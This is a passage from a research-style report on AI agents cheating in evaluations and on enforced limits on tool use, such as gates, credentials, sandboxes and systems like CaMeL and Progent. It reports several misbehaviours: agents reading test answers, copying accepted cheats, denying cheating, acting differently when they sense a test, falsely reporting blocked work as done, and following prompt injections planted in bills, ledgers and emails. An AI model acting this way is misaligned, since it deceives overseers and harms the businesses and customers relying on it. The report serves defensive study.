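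Other tests have found much more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 exercises in breaking into computer systems, each with a hidden string of text to find as proof of success. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. In the other passes, they found published solutions online or read the answer from the test's own files. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and in a harsher prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the harshest prompt, and a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, as one might expect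 if the models had learned to avoid a named method more than to avoid cheating.

Measured rates of cheating can differ between audits by a factor of a hundred. Kouremetis notes that the American standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from a similar set of exercises, while his own audit found it in 37.1 per cent of passes. The two figures have different denominators, but that can't account for most of the gap. Much depends on how thoroughly the auditor looks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, says that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable, and describes a benchmark with planted shortcuts, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Asking agents whether they cheated is also unreliable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models that the UK's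 AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Businesses increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told the agent not to treat the test cases specially, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could not pass every test, so it could only report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

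GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence didn't permit cheating, and the instructions still included the rule against it.

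When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test, so it may be better to delete it from the record, though Vaid did not test this.

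The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when it was labelled as accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, against 32 per cent if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. Starting a new session for each task therefore looks like an easy precaution for anyone who runs agents for long periods.

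Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

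Even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general resist copying cheats, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In most of these experiments, a fixed check in code assigned the "accepted" label. The check wrongly accepted one cheat, which then led other agents to copy it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. The same caution applies to any rule outside the model, because agents that can see what the rule lets through may assume that anything it mistakenly lets through is allowed.

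### From one run to a hundred

Small cheating rates add up over many runs, as small rates of wrong cancellation do. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, its chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55 per cent. For Claude Fable 5.2, which cheats in 4.1 per cent of runs, the chance is over 98 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs, so it has an 86 per cent chance of cheating at least once in two runs.

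Real runs aren't independent, and the average hides a lot of variation. A model that cheated in one of every five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also average 0.8 per cent. A business whose agents did only that kind of work would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing cheating within ten runs, while one whose work never resembled it would see none. Runs in one business also tend to share a model, a system prompt and a type of task, so whatever caused the first failure is likely to cause more. For a given average rate, this clustering means that fewer businesses have any failures, but those that do have more. The 55 per cent is therefore probably too high for a typical business, and it doesn't measure how many failures an unlucky one could have.

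Test scenarios also give agents more reason to cheat than most work does. A test of cheating has to offer some way to cheat, while an agent looking up a departure time has nothing to gain from a shortcut. Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass. The true rate of cheating on ordinary office tasks could therefore be well below the published rate.

The true failure rate could also be higher than tests show, if models behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states during its behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected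 a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust a low failure rate from any test that the model might have recognised.

### How far trained judgement carries over

Even with these failure rates, a business can't replace a model's judgement with rules alone. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The airline's policy, for example, lets an insured customer cancel for health reasons but doesn't specify whether her mother's illness counts, and a gate can't decide that.

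Gray Swan's results also support investing in training. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent presumably comes mostly from the models themselves. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". That seems right, since no business can foresee every boundary its agent might cross.

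Kutasov and colleagues found in May 2026 that good behaviour learned in training sometimes carries over to situations the developer didn't think of. In their study, training older Claude models to give advice also improved the models' own conduct. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a good score could mislead a developer if the training data looked too much like the test.

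Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with the specific experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, which found that some training methods carried over better than others, but it is a general judgement he made while setting out his team's priorities. Vaid's results fit both views. One model followed the rule in every case, while another model's cheating rate rose from 7 to 94 per cent because of what it read in a shared file.

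According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If this holds generally, it strengthens the argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) that even trivial cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

In a correction to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Before releasing the model, OpenAI said it had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably and had added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

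## How do enforced limits on tool use work?

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described a component called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. It has to meet three conditions: the program can't reach the resource without passing the check, the program can't alter the check, and the check is small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same conditions to software that checks an agent's tool calls.

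Each condition can fail in ordinary ways. If the airline's agent also has a command line with access to the booking system's password, it can cancel a ticket without calling `cancel_reservation`, so a check on that tool won't stop it. A programming agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions can alter the check. And if the check is itself a language model, nobody can verify it in the way Anderson meant.

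Narisetty and colleagues also draw on principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Two of these, least privilege and refusing by default anything no rule permits, recur in almost every design below.

### Narrowing what the agent can reach

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. An agent that only answers questions about departure times doesn't need `cancel_reservation`, and nothing a customer writes can make the harness run a tool it doesn't have.

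Limiting an agent's tools is difficult because it requires knowing in advance which ones a task will need. One defence, Tool Filter, has a model choose the tools before work starts. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the tasks with all its tools and 8 per cent with the filter, mostly because the filter had removed tools the agent needed partway through.

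Allow and deny lists give finer control because they can check a tool's arguments. In Docker's agent software, a user can allow every tool whose name starts with `read_`, allow shell commands that start with `ls` (which lists files), and deny any that start with `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights). The software checks the deny list first, then the allow list. These patterns match a command's text, not its effects. Going by the documented rules, a pattern that allows anything starting with `ls` would also match a line that starts with `ls` and then runs a second, more dangerous command.

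Limits on tool use block more bad calls when they check the arguments passed to a tool as well as which tool is called. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed scripted tasks 225 times under five levels of strictness, after corrupting about a fifth of the eligible calls with changes such as forbidden file paths. Lists of permitted tools blocked none of the corrupted calls. Adding budgets and rules about arguments blocked 60 per cent, but the share of tasks that finished properly fell from 36 to 13 per cent. The starting figure was low because the replay also simulated broken tools.

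Credentials enforce least privilege at the receiving system. Many companies give software a permanent key with broad access, which is convenient, but the key still works after the job is done. Silverlock proposes that a person write a template for each kind of task, such as reading three named tables and posting to one channel. When a task starts, the system grants, for perhaps ten minutes, only the access that both the template and the authority of whoever started the task allow. The company then maintains one policy for each kind of task, however many times the agents run it. The airline could similarly issue a credential for each conversation that covers only the logged-in customer's reservations. If someone talked the model into trying to cancel a stranger's trip, the booking system would return an error.

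### A gate for the airline

A sample rule from Brooker lets a refund agent issue refunds below 500. Software can apply that rule by looking at the call alone. To apply his limit of one refund per order, the software also has to look up the order and any earlier refunds. Most business rules require this kind of lookup, so a useful gate has to read the current state of the database.

In Sigdel and Baral's design, the gate's decision depends on the tool's name, its arguments, the context and the remaining budget. The gate can allow the call, deny it, send it for approval or change it, for example by removing a password. The gate below, an invented example for the fictional airline, can only allow or deny calls.

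```python
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return deny("This gate permits cancellations only.")
    r = state.reservations.get(args["reservation_id"])
    if r is None or r.customer != state.logged_in_customer:
        return deny("This customer has no such reservation.")
    if r.any_flight_flown:
        return deny("The customer has begun the trip. Transfer to a human.")
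    if not r.confirmed_on_form:
        return deny("Ask the customer to confirm on the form.")
    if r.cancelled_by_airline or state.now - r.booked_at <= hours(24):
        return allow()
    if r.cabin == "business":
        return allow()
    if r.insured and r.reason_on_form in ("health", "weather"):
        return allow()
    return deny("The policy gives no ground for cancelling.")
```

The customer picks a reason from a menu on the form and presses a button to confirm, so the gate doesn't have to interpret the conversation. She can lie on the form, as she could to a human clerk.

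Suppose two customers each booked an economy ticket a week ago. One has insurance and is ill. The other, the customer from the original example, has no insurance and has changed her plans. The model proposes the cancellation in both cases.

| What the gate checks | Insured customer who is ill | Uninsured customer with new plans |
|---|---|---|
| Is this her reservation? | Yes | Yes |
| Has she flown any part of it? | No | No |
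| Did she confirm on the form? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the airline cancel, or did she book within 24 hours? | No | No |
| Is it a business ticket? | No | No |
| Does she have insurance and a health or weather reason? | Yes | No |
| Result | Allow | Deny |

In the first case, the harness passes the call to the booking system. In the second, the database stays unchanged, and the model receives the sentence saying that the policy gives no ground for the call, which it can explain to the customer. If the model tries again with a more persuasive argument, it gets the same answer, because persuasion doesn't affect the gate's check. The answer can change only if the record changes, for example after an upgrade to business class.

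Such a gate can be trusted only if neither the request nor the state it depends on can change between the check and the action. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the complete request before the check and then run exactly that request. The state also needs protection. If two refund calls for the same order arrive at the same moment, both may be checked before either refund is recorded, and both will then pass. The usual remedy is for the database to do the check and the update as a single step.

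### Caps, sandboxes and delays

A cap limits how many actions an agent can take, regardless of whether they are good ideas. Sigdel and Baral's sample rules allow ten shell commands a minute, and their system can also limit retries and total cost. Without any policy, the scripted callers made 3.8 times as many calls as the tasks required. This fell to 1.4 times under the strictest policy, partly because the policy stopped many tasks early.

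A cap on the number of actions turns a limit on each action into a limit on the total loss. Brooker's sample rule keeps each refund below 500 but allows any number of them. With an added cap of ten refunds a day, the business can't lose more than 5,000 a day through that tool. However, the cap may also block legitimate refunds on a busy holiday weekend.

Agents that write and run their own code also need a sandbox. A gate in the harness checks the call to run a program, but the program can then open files and network connections without making another tool call. A sandbox restricts the program through the operating system and the network. Brooker describes an arrangement in which each agent session runs in its own isolated environment, and the network lets it send data only to a single gateway, where the rules on tools apply.

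Silverlock recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network because they can check different things. The harness can distinguish reading a record from changing it. The network can often check only a request's destination, but it also covers traffic from programs the agent has started. If a bug in the harness lets a bad request through, the network may still block it.

A business can also delay an action or make it reversible. The airline could mark a booking as "cancelling", hold the seat for an hour and email everyone on the reservation, giving the friend in the earlier example a chance to keep his seat. A file system can move deleted files to a recoverable folder. The software should also give each operation an identifier, so that a repeated request doesn't trigger a second refund. Sigdel and Baral's test tasks include such retries and recovery from half-finished writes.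 Delay helps most with deletions, bookings and payments. A business can also queue outgoing emails, but delay does little once the agent has sent data to a stranger.

### Controlling where data can go

The limits described so far would not reliably stop an otherwise normal payment to an account number that an attacker planted. The call uses a permitted tool, the amount is within the cap, and only the source of the account number is wrong.

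Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms and the software ran them because it mixed the visitor's text with its own instructions. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text, so the text could only be data. Narisetty and colleagues point out that better detection of hostile text did not solve it. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so for agents the separation has to come from outside the model.

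CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. One of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, is to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe CaMeL's components, and on this task they would work roughly as follows:

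1. A privileged model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: read the file, extract the account number and the amount, send the money.
2. The interpreter runs the program and reads the file.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the bill and returns the account number and the amount. The privileged model never sees the bill or these values.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities.
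5. Before sending the money, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy for the payment tool.

If the bill contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because no line of the program sends email. Fixing the program in advance is not enough if someone has replaced the account number in the bill, since the right steps would then pay the wrong person. The policy can use the tags to require that the recipient come from the user or another trusted source. This would block any number taken from the file, including the correct number on a genuine bill. In such cases CaMeL asks the user to endorse the action, which brings back a human decision.

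According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for the same model without it. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. With CaMeL, the model used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

CaMeL loses only seven percentage points on AgentDojo, but that benchmark favors it. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 of their own tasks do, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models they report in detail. No attack succeeded either, but attacks are easy to resist when the agent completes no tasks. Li and colleagues had also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which is how CaMeL usually gets past a blocked action.

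A business can't use either figure to predict how much less useful CaMeL would make its agent, because that depends on how much of the work the agent can plan before reading anything. Cancelling a ticket is easy to plan because the steps are the same for every customer, while "Deal with whatever is in Alice's email" is almost impossible to plan because the steps depend on the email's contents.

### CaMeL's successors

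Two systems from 2026 try to extend the approach. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each step, which CaMeL forbids its planner to do. The planner therefore writes a long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

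The system retained up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance on a standard test of computer use when it was allowed five plans per task and needed only one to work. With one plan, it retained 28 per cent. The system guarantees that an attacker can't add a step to the program, but a misleading screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch.

Girrens and Wang's SPA deals with agents that remember things between requests. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the saved invoice, any instruction hidden in it could again influence the agent. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of each saved item, and software fetches the contents later with their original labels attached. Before any tool runs, SPA also checks the whole plan and rejects it if untrusted data would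 reach an action that requires trusted data.

Girrens and Wang tested planning in advance with and without label checks. Without the checks, four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded (0.4 per cent), and the agent completed 53 per cent of its tasks. With them, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 per cent of its tasks. On this benchmark, preventing four attacks doesn't justify losing nearly half the completed tasks. The checks might be more worthwhile where attackers plant false account numbers in saved documents, though Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks hardly test that. They suggest labelling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each argument, so that an untrusted memo line wouldn't block a payment to a trusted payee.

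### Languages for writing the rules

Most businesses won't rebuild their agents around an interpreter, but they can add rules to an existing agent. Researchers have designed small languages for writing these rules.

Rules in AgentSpec, introduced by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), have three main parts: a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a set action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider is not an enforced limit, since it depends on the model's judgement.

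On a simulated household robot, the rules cut dangerous actions to zero in all ten categories of hazard. Without the rules, the robot had carried out 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in one category, breakage. Completion of safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. The rules also caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe programs run by a coding agent, and the checks took milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues had access to the test's descriptions of each risk when they wrote these rules. The results show that the language can express good rules, but they are little evidence of how well it protects against hazards its users haven't thought of.

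*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler format in which each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet a condition. The software checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents still completed nearly as many tasks.

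In other tests, agents completed fewer tasks with Progent. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent security tools, ran it with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack they had tailored to Progent succeeded no more often. But the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. On Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, agents completed between 3 and 25 per cent with Progent, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 60 per cent without a defence. When dozens of tools were available, Progent's policies gradually blocked almost everything the agent still needed.

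### Who writes the policy

Progent makes the extra model calls because it uses a language model to write its policies. Nobody can write a separate policy by hand for every request, so the model drafts one from the user's task and revises it as the agent gathers more information.

In the main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email lists. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in the email is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and a model that follows this instruction might propose adding `send_email` too.

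As a safeguard, Progent uses a solver, a type of logic software, to compare the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. A business can have a person review these changes, or it can automatically refuse or accept them all. Only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so having a person review them seems manageable.

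Shi and colleagues didn't use this safeguard in the runs behind their headline results. To simulate a careless user, they had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver blocked nothing. The fall to 1.0 per cent therefore depended on the drafting model rarely proposing a bad rule. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, successful attacks fell to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to loosen its own limits. The solver makes such loosening visible, but a person still has to reject it.

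Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a strong model at the time, to write rules for the household robot. About 96 per cent of what the rules flagged was dangerous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the dangers. A newer model would presumably miss fewer. If a model drafted the airline's gate and left out the line about flights already flown, the gate would make the same mistake for every customer who had already started their trip.

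A rule that a model drafts once is much closer to an enforced limit than one that it keeps rewriting during the task, even if the software applies both exactly. A person can read the drafted rule, test it on old bookings and correct it before any customer writes in, and from then on it behaves the same way every time. If the model revises the rule during the task, an attacker can influence the changes.

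Silverlock would allow no changes to permissions while a task is running. His system reviews the logs of finished tasks and proposes removing unused permissions or adding ones whose absence made legitimate work fail. The policy's owner decides whether to approve each change, and approved changes apply only to future tasks. He warns against trusting the logs too far, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

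### The case for limits outside the model

In January 2026, Brooker argued for making agents safe by constraining their actions while leaving their thinking alone. A conventional program follows fixed steps and gets stuck when something unexpected happens. Businesses want agents because they are "flexible, adaptive, creative", and can find a way forward that nobody planned. In his view, constraining how an agent thinks therefore works against the reason for having it. He agrees that training and careful prompts help an agent succeed at its work, but considers them insufficient for safety.

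Silverlock, writing for Cloudflare in August 2026, argues that there is less to judge when an agent can do less. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night and posts a summary. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post to one finance channel. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until the system has cut off access to the processor and the support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but both the harness and the network block the attempt. The agent can't leak the history through the summary either, because the summary can contain only a status and totals.

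This is a cruder version of CaMeL's approach. It restricts the whole task once sensitive data arrives instead of tracking each value separately, so it is easier to add to existing systems. But it also blocks legitimate work. If the agent finds a real discrepancy in the ledgers and needs to contact the support desk, someone has to authorise a new task.

Both writers have a commercial interest in these controls. Cloudflare sells network and access controls of this kind, and Brooker's article promotes AgentCore, a product of his employer, Amazon Web Services. Neither reports a test of the design he recommends. This is a reason to doubt that businesses could easily adopt these designs, or that the designs would block little useful work. It is a weaker reason to doubt the central argument, because anyone can check that a credential without permission to send money can't be used to send it.

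The argument holds only if somebody can state the limit in advance, and Silverlock admits that for some agents nobody can yet do so. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent, and only Alice may see revenue figures. The agent summarises a discussion that draws on those figures, and Bob then asks about the discussion. The agent may leak the figures to Bob if it uses everything it has read, but it becomes much less useful to Alice if it uses only what both of them may see. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end.

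## What do enforced limits stop, and what do they miss?

Brooker and Silverlock argue for enforced limits but don't test any. In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested some by adding four gates to an updated version of the fictional airline.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and attempted 50 customer requests five times each. Without gates, it succeeded in 74 of the 250 runs (29.6 per cent). In 78 per cent of the failures, or about 137 runs, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error, so the airline would have had no signal that anything needed fixing. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong state.

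With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 runs, or 42.0 per cent. A replication with new random seeds and 15 attempts per request found nearly the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as the share of requests it got right on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

A gate can only help directly where it blocks something, so Reddy and colleagues split the requests. Success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 requests where a gate blocked at least one call, and by 5.0 points on the other 24, a difference that could be chance. The weighted average gives the overall gain:

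(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) / 50 ≈ 12.4 points

The gates worked best against a customer who lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled the request correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate took the facts from the database, so the lie made no difference.

### One good gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the same request and counted the block as right if that solution also avoided the call.

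| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked rightly | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the policy | 161 | 161 | 100 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| Baggage changes must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 100 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain in success. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered success, by about 2 points. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the credit they give it, though perhaps the other gates caught some of the same calls. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, even in the case of the passenger gate, which was never wrong.

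There are other reasons for caution. The team wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 requests. They didn't check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked just as well. When a gate blocked a call, the agent also received the reason, and some of the gain may come from that explanation.

### Where gates helped less

In the online shop, where the tools already check most of the rules, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a coding error that blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked whether calls were well formed never fired in 200 tasks.

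The airline's gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs even with a stronger model, GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 61.2 per cent of runs without gates and 71.6 per cent with them. The confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated the result. On three requests, the gates seem to have made GPT-5.2 do worse.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested stricter software on five open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They wrote rules for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs, without the rules and none with them. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the rules and 70.9 per cent when the software reported which rule the agent had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell to 68.9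 per cent when the software blocked actions without giving a reason, and that drop probably wasn't due to chance.

The rules did what their designers wanted with only a small drawback, but unlike the airline gates, they didn't make the agents better at the job. One likely reason is that the rules had less to stop. Only 2 per cent of the runs without rules contained a forbidden change, whereas the airline gates blocked something in a third of GPT-4o mini's runs.

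### When the model expects a gate

The GAP benchmark also tested a gate that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from tool results. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak whenever a model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained the planted details. Under the neutral prompt, the gate lowered the leak rate in all six models, by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7).

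The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the gate as without it. Cartagena and Teixeira found no deterrent effect, and note that they would probably have missed one smaller than 10 to 13 points. But their test could hardly have detected an effect of any size, because a model learned about the gate only when it blocked a call, and by then the attempt had already been counted. In preliminary observations of what models did after a block, some stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported finishing work that the gate had prevented.

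Claude tried to read four production credentials in a run with the gate switched on. The request was for it to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies, and the system prompt encouraged tool use. Claude recognised the manipulation but went ahead, reasoning that "The tools have their own access controls built in".

People at work do something similar when they request access to a file and let the system decide. That is sensible when the system has at least as much information as they do, but here the model had more than the gate. It had read the manipulative request, while the gate checked only who was asking for which credential. The model also could not detect the gate, because its prompt and tool descriptions were the same in the runs without one.

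This matters for any business that relies on two layers of protection. Suppose a model complies with one improper request in 100, and the gate lets through one in 100 of the calls it should block. If the two fail independently, one improper request in 10,000 succeeds. If the model stops refusing improper requests because it expects a gate to block them, one in 100 succeeds. If the business has also left out the gate because the model normally refuses such requests, all of them succeed.

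Long before there were AI agents, security researchers argued about whether adding safeguards always improves security. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons: one cause can defeat every layer at once, people check less carefully when others are also checking, and people take more risks when they feel protected. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that the outcome depends on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. Bunn instead made each extra guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, and the force's effectiveness never collapsed.

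Bunn's answer seems right for agents too. If a model relies on a gate, that is a reason to measure how much, by testing the model both with and without telling it that a gate exists, but not a reason to remove the gate. Cartagena and Teixeira never told their models about a gate, so their results don't establish how much models rely on one.

### What a gate guarantees

A working gate prevents the harness from carrying out any call that the written rule forbids, based on the records at that moment. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that taking a tool away from a model reduces the probability of misuse to zero, whereas persuading the model not to use it only lowers that probability. Similarly, a working gate keeps the chance of a forbidden cancellation at zero, rather than merely low, however many customers write in.

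The guarantee holds only if the rule is right, the records are accurate, and every call that matters passes through the gate. Sankar and colleagues state these conditions for their own system. Their proofs establish that the software applies the written rules correctly to any history of calls, but they can't establish that those rules match the company's policy. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them, and the proofs wouldn't reveal anything those people overlooked.

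There are also rules that no gate can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that if actions can't be undone, a gate can enforce only rules of the form "this must never happen". Such a rule can depend on the past. For example, a gate can keep a running total and stop an agent from sending any recipient more than a set amount per day. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation happens. A business can often get around this by requiring confirmation before payment.

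Most importantly, the guarantee covers a single action, not the whole task. On one airline request, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five times. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models sometimes look for another unsafe route after a block, or invent a customer's identifier to get past an identity check. Another rule may stop the new route, but only if someone thought to write it.

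### Harm that the rules miss

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. If the airline's agent tells an insured customer that her illness doesn't count, she may pay for a flight she could have cancelled, and no gate will stop this because the agent called no tool. Sankar and colleagues tested their software on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and found that in customer service and travel, attacks whose harm was in the agent's reply succeeded 41 per cent of the time without the software and 30 per cent with it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, also kept working because they needed only a harmful reply.

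Harm can also come from a series of calls that are each allowed. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of an agent that looks up a list of patients, queries a medication database, and combines the results into something it should not reveal. They cite an attack called STAC, which chained harmless-looking calls and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written AgentSpec rules did not fire on attacks of this kind, because each call satisfied its rule.

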